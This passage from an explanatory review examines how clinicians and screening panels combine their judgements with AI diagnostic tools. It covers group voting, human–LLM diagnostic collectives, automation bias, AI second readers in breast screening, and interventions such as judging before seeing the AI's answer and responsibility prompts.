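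Blanchard and colleagues also found that voting lowered accuracy in 5 of the 12 cases with patients played by actors, where GPs working without computer help were right 48% of the time on average. On the easier written cases, where the average was 63%, it lowered accuracy in only 1 of 9. The 50% dividing line is not exact when there are many possible diagnoses. A correct diagnosis can win with 40% of the votes if the other 60% are scattered across several wrong ones. If enough of the mistaken doctors agree on one wrong diagnosis to outvote the correct one, larger groups will choose the wrong answer more reliably.

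These groups don't necessarily judge worse when every member uses the same computer aid. Some GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses, based on the patient's age, sex and main complaint, before gathering information. Voting was most accurate among these GPs, and it did harm for only 2 of the 12 patients played by actors, instead of 5. The early list's advantage also grew with group size, unlike that of a list shown only after a first diagnosis. The early list probably helped because it suggested several possibilities and left the GPs to work out which one fitted. An AI system that gives every GP the same single answer is more likely to lead them to the same mistake.

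### AI as a member of the group

An AI system can also be one of the independent reviewers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five large language models. It used 2,133 cases from the same platform as Barnett and colleagues, with 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians. Each model received the same case descriptions as the physicians and listed the five most likely diagnoses. Neither group saw the other's answers. A scoring rule then combined the lists, giving more weight to sources that had done better on a separate set of cases.

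Groups that mixed physicians and models generally did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians improved the group's answers more than adding another physician did. Adding a single physician also improved every model's answers, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

This happened because physicians and models missed different diagnoses. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65%. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both answers were wrong, so r was higher between two models than between a model and a physician. A doctor who checks one chatbot's diagnosis with another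 may therefore get a less independent second opinion than she expects.

The five models, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.0, are now old, and only Claude 3 Opus appears among the 21 models compared in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. Physicians may help newer models less, since they helped the most accurate of the five the least. If an AI becomes much more accurate than the doctors, giving everyone an equal vote could make the group less accurate than the AI alone, because the doctors could outvote it when it is right. Weighting votes by past accuracy reduces this problem, but someone has to keep measuring that accuracy as the models change.

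Combining the judgments of doctors and AI might not remove a bias about patients. Zöller and colleagues did not test for such a bias, but they cite evidence that language models have repeated race-based claims about medicine. If physicians hold the same beliefs as the models, combining their judgments leaves the shared bias b unchanged, even if their other mistakes differ.

Unlike most clinicians who use AI, the physicians in this study also made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. If they had read the models' lists first, their answers would probably have been more alike, and some of the rescued diagnoses might have disappeared. Zöller and colleagues suggest that a hospital ask for another doctor's opinion only if the first doctor disagrees with the AI or is unsure. This would save time, but nobody would recheck a case where the doctor and the AI confidently agreed on the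 wrong diagnosis.

### Exchanging estimates with colleagues

The doctors in these pooling studies had no contact with each other. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021) tested whether clinicians treat patients more equally after learning what their colleagues think. They ran seven trials without AI, each with 120 American clinicians, for a total of 840. Every clinician watched one of two videos, in which either a white man or a Black woman played a patient with chest pain from the same script. Goh and colleagues later used these videos in their GPT-4 trial.

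Clinicians estimated the patient's chance of a major cardiac event within 30 days, for which the best answer was 16%. They then chose one of four treatments:

- a daily low-dose aspirin and a return visit in a week, which was unsafe
- a daily low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days
- a full-dose aspirin and immediate referral to the emergency department, which guidelines recommend
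- a full-dose aspirin and urgent cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure that was premature for this patient

Each clinician answered three times and earned $30 if their final choice matched the guideline. In each trial, 80 clinicians formed two networks of 40, one for each patient. Before the second and third answers, each saw the average risk estimate of the same four anonymous colleagues, but not which treatments those colleagues had chosen or why. The other 40 clinicians watched the video again and reconsidered alone.

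At first, clinicians recommended the guideline treatment for the white man in 22% of responses and for the Black woman in 14%. After clinicians reflected alone, the rate rose by 1 percentage point for the man and 3 points for the woman. Neither increase was statistically significant, and a significant gap remained. In the networks, the rate for the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, while the rate for the white man did not change significantly.

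Colleagues' estimates also made the choices safer overall. Across both patients, the share of clinicians who would have sent the patient away for a week fell by 11.8 percentage points in the networks and by 1.6 points among those who worked alone. Premature catheterisation fell by 2.8 points in the networks but rose by 3.1 points among those who worked alone. With more time to think, clinicians working alone made somewhat more aggressive choices, but their choices did not become fairer.

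Sharing risk estimates reduced the gap even though clinicians' first estimates had been about equally accurate for both patients. Centola and colleagues explain that better estimates led some clinicians to abandon the unsafe option, which more of them had initially chosen for the Black woman (29.9%) than for the white man (23.4%). If this is right, sharing estimates reduced the disparity by correcting individual errors that were more common for the Black woman, and nobody had to notice a bias. Sharing estimates might do much less in a group whose members all misjudge the risk in the same way.

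The estimates improved partly because the average of four colleagues' estimates is less noisy than one person's. Centola and colleagues also found that clinicians whose first estimates were accurate changed them less, and argue that this gave accurate people more influence. Some of that pattern is automatic, since a person with an extreme estimate has further to move towards the average. The argument also depends on accurate people changing their estimates less than others do. If everyone had just seen the same wrong AI estimate, the people who changed least might be those who agreed with it.

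The final gap between the two patients in the networks was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but this doesn't prove that clinicians treated them equally. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 22% of the time. The test compared only seven trial results for each patient, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap. Even after the exchange, nearly three quarters of clinicians recommended something other than guideline care for the Black woman.

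Each patient was also played by a single actor, so the effect may partly reflect the two actors. The initial bias did not reappear in Goh and colleagues' trial. Centola and colleagues recruited through Reddit, Facebook and a hospital training programme, and their clinicians were probably younger than average. The result is good evidence that colleagues' estimates can improve a decision when time alone does not, but weaker evidence that they remove bias.

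### Two people watching the same machine

A second reviewer may add little if both people rely on the same automated aid. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that with an automated aid, two-person crews made as many errors on simulated flights as students working alone. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each.

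Crews would have missed far fewer events if their two members had erred independently. If each person missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce (1.85 out of 6), both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 out of 6. With 48 crews and 48 solo students, the experiment would probably have detected a drop that large. However, the co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, so the crews were not quite two full reviewers.

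Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Students who were told they could check the aid's instructions against their other instruments made 3.84 commission errors on average, and those told they must check made 3.31. Students who also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them made 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. It is easier to remember to check an instruction on the screen than to keep searching for a problem the aid has not flagged. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either type of error.

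People may also try less hard when they know somebody else is doing the same job. Psychologists call this social loafing, and according to *Making better decisions in groups*, it is more likely when people believe that nobody can identify their contribution or that the group can do without it. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people checked an automated system for failures alongside other tasks. Those who shared the checking with a partner, and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when both partners' findings were combined, the pairs did no better than one person.

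Double reading of images may suffer less. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search grainy pictures resembling mammograms for a letter E and ignore the letter F. Only 10% of the pictures contained a target. Participants moved a small window over each picture to bring it into focus, which let the researcher measure how much they searched and for how long.

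In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Inspectors who believed they had a partner worked as hard as those who worked alone. Solo inspectors found about 40% of the targets and pairs found about 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent solo inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms over 320 pictures (3.0, compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors), as expected if a mark from either person counts.

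In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each picture, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference from first inspectors was statistically significant, but the difference from people working alone was not. Knowing that a colleague would see their marks may have made the first inspectors more careful. No marks appeared in the last quarter of the pictures, although there were still targets to find. Second inspectors then found 3.05 of the nine targets on average, close to the 3.21 for people working alone, and pairs found about 67%.

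Those results are encouraging, but Cymek calculated each pair's score afterwards by combining the results of two people who had never seen each other's work. In the second experiment, the marks came from a script that imitated a very reliable colleague. It sometimes missed targets but never marked a harmless spot, so the experiment did not test whether a second inspector would accept a first inspector's false alarm. The participants were also volunteers from a university's pool who searched for letters, so the results may not apply to radiologists searching for cancer.

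Workload may explain why sharing a task did more harm in some experiments than in others. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who could see a reliable partner's ratings cut their own checking substantially, but those who could not see the ratings did not. A busy radiologist who gets interrupted may be more like these people than like someone whose only task is to find letters.

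Individual feedback seems to help. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people in pairs who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than one person did. A hospital could try the same by recording each reader's verdict before the readers confer and later telling each reader which cancers they missed.

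## What happens when AI joins two-reader breast screening?

When AI replaces the second reader in British breast screening, the service finds about as many cancers with far less reading but many more arbitrations. The AI flags more cancers than a second human reader does, but the panels that review the cases it flags dismiss most of those extra cancers.

### From mammogram to recall

In the British programme, two readers examine each mammogram in turn, and at some centres the second can see the first reader's decision. If both clear the woman, she returns to routine screening. If they disagree, her case goes to arbitration. If both want to recall her, many centres send her straight to an assessment clinic, while others send these cases to arbitration. The arbitrators review the images and the readers' notes and drawings, then make the final decision.

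Reading practice varied across the 46 English centres in CO-OPS, a trial of more than a million women between 2012 and 2014 (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*). Thirteen centres left arbitration to a third reader, and the other 33 used a group of two or more. For 34.2% of the women, the second reader could not see the first opinion because the software showed the word "Entered" in its place. This protection is weak, since reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers reveal the first opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Arbitration rates also varied across the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, from 2.7% to 12.1% of women, and the highest rate was at a service that arbitrates every proposed recall.

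Second readers are more likely to agree with a first reader's recall if they can see it, but seeing a clearance makes little difference. Cooper and colleagues estimated that, for women at their first screen, second readers agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when they could see the first reader's opinion and 69.8% when they could not. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader wanted a recall about 2.3% of the time either way. At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, a copied recall skips the arbitration that might have spared the woman a visit to the clinic.

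When second readers could not see the first opinion, the service recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96%, compared with 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. Part of the difference in recall must have another cause, because the first readers in those cases also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier opinion to see. In a Dutch programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, sensitivity was 83% when the first opinion was hidden and 76% when it was visible. Independent readers disagree more often, and the value of those disagreements depends on how the service settles them.

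### What a second human reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used CO-OPS data on 805,206 women at 33 centres to measure the second reader's contribution. The first reader recalled 4.76% of the women, and the second reader's additional recalls raised the total to 6.19%. Arbitration then cut the total to 4.08%, which is lower than the first reader's rate alone.

The service detected 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted. That is one extra cancer for about every 1,300 women screened. About one in 18 of the women whom only the second reader wanted to recall had cancer, compared with one in six of those whom the first reader wanted to recall. The true yield may be a little higher, because these counts exclude cancers that arbitration wrongly dismissed.

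The additional cancers also tended to be less advanced. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, versus 16.7 mm for the others, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Finding a cancer when it is small may save a life, but some small, slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the woman. Cooper and colleagues note that this is why experts still debate how much double reading achieves.

An AI second reader would therefore have to find roughly one cancer in eleven that the first reader misses, without sending too many cases to arbitration. It would at least avoid the human tendency to be swayed by the first reader's opinion, because it judges the images without seeing that opinion.

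### Replacing the second reader

Warren and colleagues tested such a replacement on past mammograms from two London centres. Of the 50,000 women, 45,602 remained after the researchers excluded some, mostly because the AI could not process their cases. The researchers paired the first reader's original verdict with either the original second reader's verdict or the AI's. When the centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers made a new decision.

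The 22 readers handled 8,732 arbitrations. They had an average of 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. The AI's developer trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the true outcome. In the study, each pair looked at the current and earlier images before seeing the first reader's notes and, in the AI arm, the AI's boxes. The pairs also made new arbitration decisions on the all-human cases, so both arms of the comparison used study decisions rather than real clinical ones.

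The researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough to count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and next-round cancers, which readers find at the next screen three years later. The table gives the share of cancers flagged and the share of healthy women cleared. Before arbitration, a woman counts as flagged if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
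|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared (44,879) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The two human readers start at 100% in the first row because that row contains only cancers the original readers caught. Overall sensitivity looks low because just over half of the cancers were found only later, and some of those may not have been visible at the time of screening.

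After arbitration, sensitivity was only 1.2 percentage points higher with AI than with two human readers (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), which met the researchers' standard for being no worse. The AI arm lost most of its advantage on the 371 cancers that appeared later. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had flagged about 124 of them, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, the numbers were 31 and 21.

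The panels seem to have recalled about the same number of women regardless of who flagged cases for review. Final recall rates were between 3.7% and 4.3% in both arms at both centres, although the panels in the AI arm had many more false alarms to review. If a panel keeps to its usual recall rate, it will dismiss most of the additional alarms. It will recall the women with the extra cancers only if it can tell their cases apart from the false alarms.

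### Were the panels biased against the AI?

Xi and Golden (2026) work at Google, which developed the AI system. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, they write that panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI's correct recall of 93 women with cancer. These decisions were wrong in hindsight, but they may have been reasonable given what the panels could see.

Most of these alarms were false. Along with the 93 women who had cancer, the panels overruled the AI's recall of 2,307 healthy women. About 4% of the women they dismissed this way therefore had cancer within 39 months, compared with 20% of the women recalled in the AI arm. To catch all 93 cancers by accepting every such alarm, the panels would have had to recall about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer.

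Many of the 93 alarms also correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong place. Warren and colleagues found that the AI had boxed the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour site was known. In 24 others it had boxed only the tumour, in 20 it had boxed the tumour along with harmless areas, and in four it had found one tumour but missed another. A panel that sees harmless tissue inside a wrong box has judged that box correctly, even if the woman has a tumour elsewhere.

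Some of the AI's apparent early detections were probably coincidence. It boxed something in 7% of healthy women. At that rate, even with no ability to detect cancer early, it would have boxed something in about 26 of the 371 women whose cancers appeared later. It did so in about 105, which suggests it detected some of these cancers early, but fewer than the count of flagged women implies.

The second London centre provides some evidence on the other side. It arbitrates every proposed recall, so its panels saw all the alarms. When both readers were human, the panels upheld the flags on about 14 of 29 later-appearing cancers (48%), compared with 30% of the false alarms. In the AI arm, they upheld about 15 of 63 (24%), compared with 25% of the false alarms. The panels could apparently tell some later-appearing cancers from false alarms when humans had flagged them, but not in the AI arm. The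 numbers are small, but the difference may have arisen because the AI flagged signs that people can't confirm by eye, or because the panels took its boxes less seriously.

Thirteen of the 93 cancers look like clearer mistakes, because the original NHS readers had found them in the same images. But the panels also dismissed cancers of this kind without AI, about 26 of the 352 in the all-human arm compared with about 24 in the AI arm, so ordinary variation between panels could explain these dismissals.

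Of the 21 readers who answered a survey after the study, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it raised too many alarms over calcifications, which are specks of calcium that are often harmless, and twelve thought it unreliable when a woman had earlier images, which it can't access. Its extra boxes may also have done harm, because a reader who has just dismissed two boxes on a mammogram may give the third less attention. Cancers on which the panels overruled the AI came with an average of 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

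The panels' decisions look more reasonable than biased, at least where the AI had boxed the wrong place. Their decisions about the 24 women with a single correct finding are harder to explain as reasonable. Warren and colleagues could not test whether knowing that AI was involved affected the decisions, because their readers always knew which cases involved it.

### Correcting a machine and correcting a colleague

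*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. It used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, a second reader saw boxes drawn either by a commercial AI system or by one of five radiologists. The boxes looked the same either way. In a randomly chosen half of the readings, the researchers told the second reader whether the boxes came from a radiologist or from AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers, and each could accept, dismiss or add boxes. There was no arbitration, so the second reader's decision was final.

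As first reader, the AI classified 74.0% of breasts correctly, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists. It was less accurate mainly because it raised more false alarms. The second readers narrowed the gap, but final accuracy was still lower when the AI had read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist had (85.0%).

Sossavi and colleagues asked two questions about this gap. One was how replacing a human first reader with this AI changes the final decisions, which is the *total effect*. The odds of a correct final decision fell by about a quarter (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). This effect combines the quality of the first reading with the second reader's response to it.

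The *controlled direct effect* compares second readers' performance after the AI with their performance after a human first reader, in cases where the AI and the human were both right or both wrong. Second readers had about twice the odds of a correct final decision after the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Most of this advantage came from dismissing the AI's false alarms.

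A simplified example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that out of 100 breasts, the AI gets 26 wrong and a radiologist gets 15 wrong. If second readers correct 40% of the radiologist's errors, nine remain. If their odds of correcting an AI error are about twice as high, as in the study, they correct about 59% of the AI's errors, and about 11 remain. More of the AI's errors remain because it makes more to begin with, even though second readers correct a larger share of them.

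The controlled direct effect compares AI and radiologist first readings that were equally wrong, but the AI's errors may have been easier to spot, so the effect does not prove that radiologists are more suspicious of machines. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms over large benign calcifications, which are usually obvious, but only 21% of those over benign masses. If radiologists rarely make such obvious errors, the errors they do make will be harder for a second reader to correct, whatever that reader thinks of AI.

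The random disclosure is better evidence about attitudes. The correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when second readers knew who had read first. These rates appear to be shares of all readings (60 and 84 out of 440), including those with no error to correct, so they don't mean that readers missed more than 80% of errors. Counted by breast, second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors, or 48%.

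Sossavi and colleagues suggest that openness about AI encourages scrutiny, which is plausible, especially since they had told the second readers how accurate the AI was and where it tended to fail. But both rates include cases read first by AI and cases read first by radiologists, and knowing that a colleague had drawn the boxes may also have changed how readers treated them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for disclosing who read first, but weaker evidence that the AI label itself made the difference.

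Scrutiny also led second readers to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly boxed in 13 readings, while none dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had boxed. These dismissals lowered final sensitivity in the AI-first cases by about seven percentage points, enough to explain why it was 85.2%, compared with 90.7% when a radiologist had read first. Prejudice against AI probably does not explain all 13, because in six the reader did not know that the boxes came from AI. Most of the lesions were small or subtle, and one of the two examples that Sossavi and colleagues illustrate also had a false alarm in the other breast. They also mention the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which the AI's flags carried less weight in consensus discussions than radiologists' flags did.

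The experiment differed greatly from ordinary screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Adjusted to a realistic cancer rate, their decisions would mean 208 recalls per 1,000 women with AI first and 168 with a radiologist first, compared with about 40 for the London panels. Readers this ready to recall women may treat AI alarms quite differently from a panel that tries to keep recalls down.

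### Adding AI to two human readers

A service can also keep both human readers and use AI only to pick out cases for another look after they have cleared them. The GEMINI study did this with real patients in and around Aberdeen (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two readers, and a third if they disagreed, decided whether to recall each woman without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammograms again, this time with the AI's boxes shown on the images.

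The AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women for another review by senior readers. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, seven of them invasive, beyond the 106 that routine reading had found. Four of the women had already been through arbitration, so in these cases a box drawn by the AI led the senior readers to reverse a decision that colleagues had considered carefully.

The senior readers reviewed 63% of the cases in 30 seconds or less each. From these they recalled seven women, three of whom had cancer. From the 16 cases that took more than two minutes, they recalled five women and found two cancers. They most often dismissed an alarm because the area had not changed since the last mammogram (54% of dismissals). An experienced reader can compare two images in seconds, so speed alone is poor evidence of carelessness.

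Unlike in ordinary arbitration, De Vries and colleagues told the senior readers to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. Even so, the readers dismissed 96% of the alarms. One in five of the women they recalled had cancer, about the same proportion as in the centre's routine screening. But the researchers do not yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women whose alarms the readers dismissed had a cancer that the AI had correctly flagged. Warren and colleagues could count their 93 only because they used old mammograms.

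*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) is a German study of a similar arrangement with 15,356 women. AI acted as a third reader, and any case it scored in the highest risk category went to a consensus conference. This added 861 cases to the 1,403 that the two human readers had referred. The conference recalled 149 more women as a result and found ten more cancers.

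The German conference recalled about 17% of the additional cases and found one cancer for every 15 extra recalls. The Aberdeen readers recalled 4% of theirs and found one cancer for every five extra recalls. This suggests that the result depends heavily on who reviews the alarms, though it doesn't prove that the Aberdeen readers judged better, because the AI systems and the patients also differed.

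In the German study, the human readers also found 13 cancers that the AI had not put in its highest risk category. Four of them were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a slower-growing type. Two human readers can still catch cancers that the AI ranks too low, but keeping both saves no work. In Aberdeen, the extra review increased the number of readings by 6% and recalls by 11%.

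De Vries and colleagues therefore simulated a combined arrangement, in which the AI also replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader that a woman is healthy. This would have cut human readings by up to 31% while still detecting the 11 extra cancers. The simulation assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that no colleague would check their all-clears, but they might take more care or come to rely on the AI.

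### Fewer readings, more arbitration

AI saves time on routine reading, but some of that time goes into arbitration. Kelly and colleagues estimated both effects across five services, assuming that Google's AI replaced the second reader wherever it could process the images. Routine human readings fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitrations rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

How much time this saves depends on how long an arbitration takes. Kelly and colleagues assumed that it takes as long as five routine readings, which gives a total saving of 32%. The saving would fall to about 21% if an arbitration took as long as ten readings, and would disappear only at about 25 readings. However, time saved on routine readings may not be available for arbitrations, because some services let radiographers do the readings but not the arbitrations. A centre could end up with radiographers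 who have spare time and a longer queue of cases for its radiologists.

The amount of extra work also depends on a centre's existing arbitration rules. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, but by 22% at the one that arbitrates every proposed recall, where panels were already busy. Across both arms and both centres, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations (93%) were for women without cancer.

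Simulations that leave out the arbitration panel's judgement can make AI look better than it would be in use. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise cancer detection from about 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women before arbitration. When Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate at two of these services, the final detection rates were 7.6 per 1,000 with two human readers and 7.8 with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

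The Swedish MASAI trial avoided some of this work by changing how many people read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. Half of the women, chosen at random, had standard double reading. For the other half, AI scored each mammogram, and one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores while two read those with high scores. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In an earlier analysis of the trial, cited by de Vries and colleagues, AI-supported screening reduced the reading workload by 44%.

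Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Removing the second reader from low-risk mammograms may have caused a few cancers to be missed, and the AI's help may have caught more than that number elsewhere.

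The main danger of this arrangement is an omission error, in which the AI gives a low score to a mammogram with a visible tumour and the only radiologist who reads it is reassured. No second reader or panel would then see the case, and the tumour would probably be found as an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screening rounds. Interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial rules out a large increase in missed cancers but not a small one.

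## Can a single reviewer be made more independent of the AI?

A single reviewer can perhaps be made a little more independent of the AI, but nobody has yet found a remedy that works reliably. Having clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's did not help in an experiment with a failing AI. A reminder of responsibility, shown when the doctor and the AI disagreed, raised accuracy in one short online trial. Warnings and explanations have had mixed results. Training did not solve the problem in the experiments with physicians and with students on simulated flights.

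### Judging first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before the evidence may treat it as a starting point and notice mainly the evidence that fits it, which psychologists call anchoring. With cognitive forcing, she examines the evidence and records her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so she can use the answer to check a view she has already formed.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI that kept getting worse. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing each sound. The other half first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change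 their own.

The researchers told all participants at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something had broken.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Participants who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer were less accurate on the last ten (52%) than those who saw the answer first (65%). Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

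The unaided first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so participants who judged first must have been changing right answers to wrong ones. This makes tiredness an unlikely explanation for the fall. The mismatched pictures are also unlikely to explain it, because participants gave their first answers on the same pictures.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they began to doubt the AI. Confidence in the first answers had clearly dropped by the third set of ten sounds, but trust in the AI had clearly dropped only by the fourth. The researchers call this finding exploratory, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time when working alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she expects to disagree with the AI in 27% of cases and expects it to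 be right in 24 of every 27 disagreements, so it is sensible for her to defer to it.

A reviewer who judges each case before seeing the AI's answer will disagree with the AI in 75% of cases if it is always wrong. She may notice that they disagree more often than before, but without feedback on her answers she can't tell whether she or the AI has got worse. She therefore has no reason to prefer her own judgement to the AI's.

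The experiment is stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it does harm. The two groups scored about the same over all 40 sounds, so those who judged first probably did slightly better earlier on. For the gap on the last ten sounds, the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, which includes zero. The AI's decline was also unusually steep and always in the same order. A real fault might come and go or affect only some patients, which would make it harder to notice. But a doctor with a real patient would have more information than one recording.

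Other physicians have also given up their own correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases unaided and with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

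Judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion also showed no advantage when the AI was good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases in an hour and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group had the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps from the start. The other worked through each case with ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted its answers into the AI and saw the AI's opinion. The AI could also show the two opinions side by side, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

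Physicians who judged first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The gap between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the difference −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

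One possible reason is that when the physician went first, her answers influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when it had read them, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A hospital could avoid this by recording the physician's first answer where the AI can't read it, though Everett and colleagues did not test that. They also planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial is weak evidence on whether judging first helps physicians resist bad advice.

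Everett and colleagues credit the special instructions for the overall gain, because an earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 had found no significant benefit. But about a third of the physicians in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so familiarity could explain part of the difference.

### Saying who is responsible

A doctor who thinks the AI shares the blame for mistakes may check its advice less carefully. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether different statements about responsibility change how well doctors diagnose. The analysis covered 96 hospital doctors, in four groups of 24, who each diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. For each case, the doctor gave a first diagnosis, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from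 GPT-5.2, and could revise the first diagnosis if the two differed.

Liu and Wu gave the control group no statement about responsibility. They told a second group that the doctor alone was responsible, and a third that the doctor and the AI shared responsibility equally. The fourth group had what they call dynamic responsibility, a prompt that appeared whenever a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's and told the doctor to check the information and take responsibility for the final decision.

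| Responsibility | Share of final diagnoses that were right | Calibration (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Doctor alone | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Calibration is the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, a doctor whose confidence averages 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and who is right 60% of the time, is off by 0.15. Liu and Wu describe calculating the gap separately for each diagnosis, with accuracy scored as 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. But an average gap of 0.040 would then require almost complete confidence in the right answers and almost none in the wrong ones, so the figures probably compare average confidence with average accuracy.

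The dynamic prompt raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling doctors that they alone were responsible made no measurable difference. Sharing responsibility equally clearly made calibration worse. Accuracy was also lower, though that could be chance.

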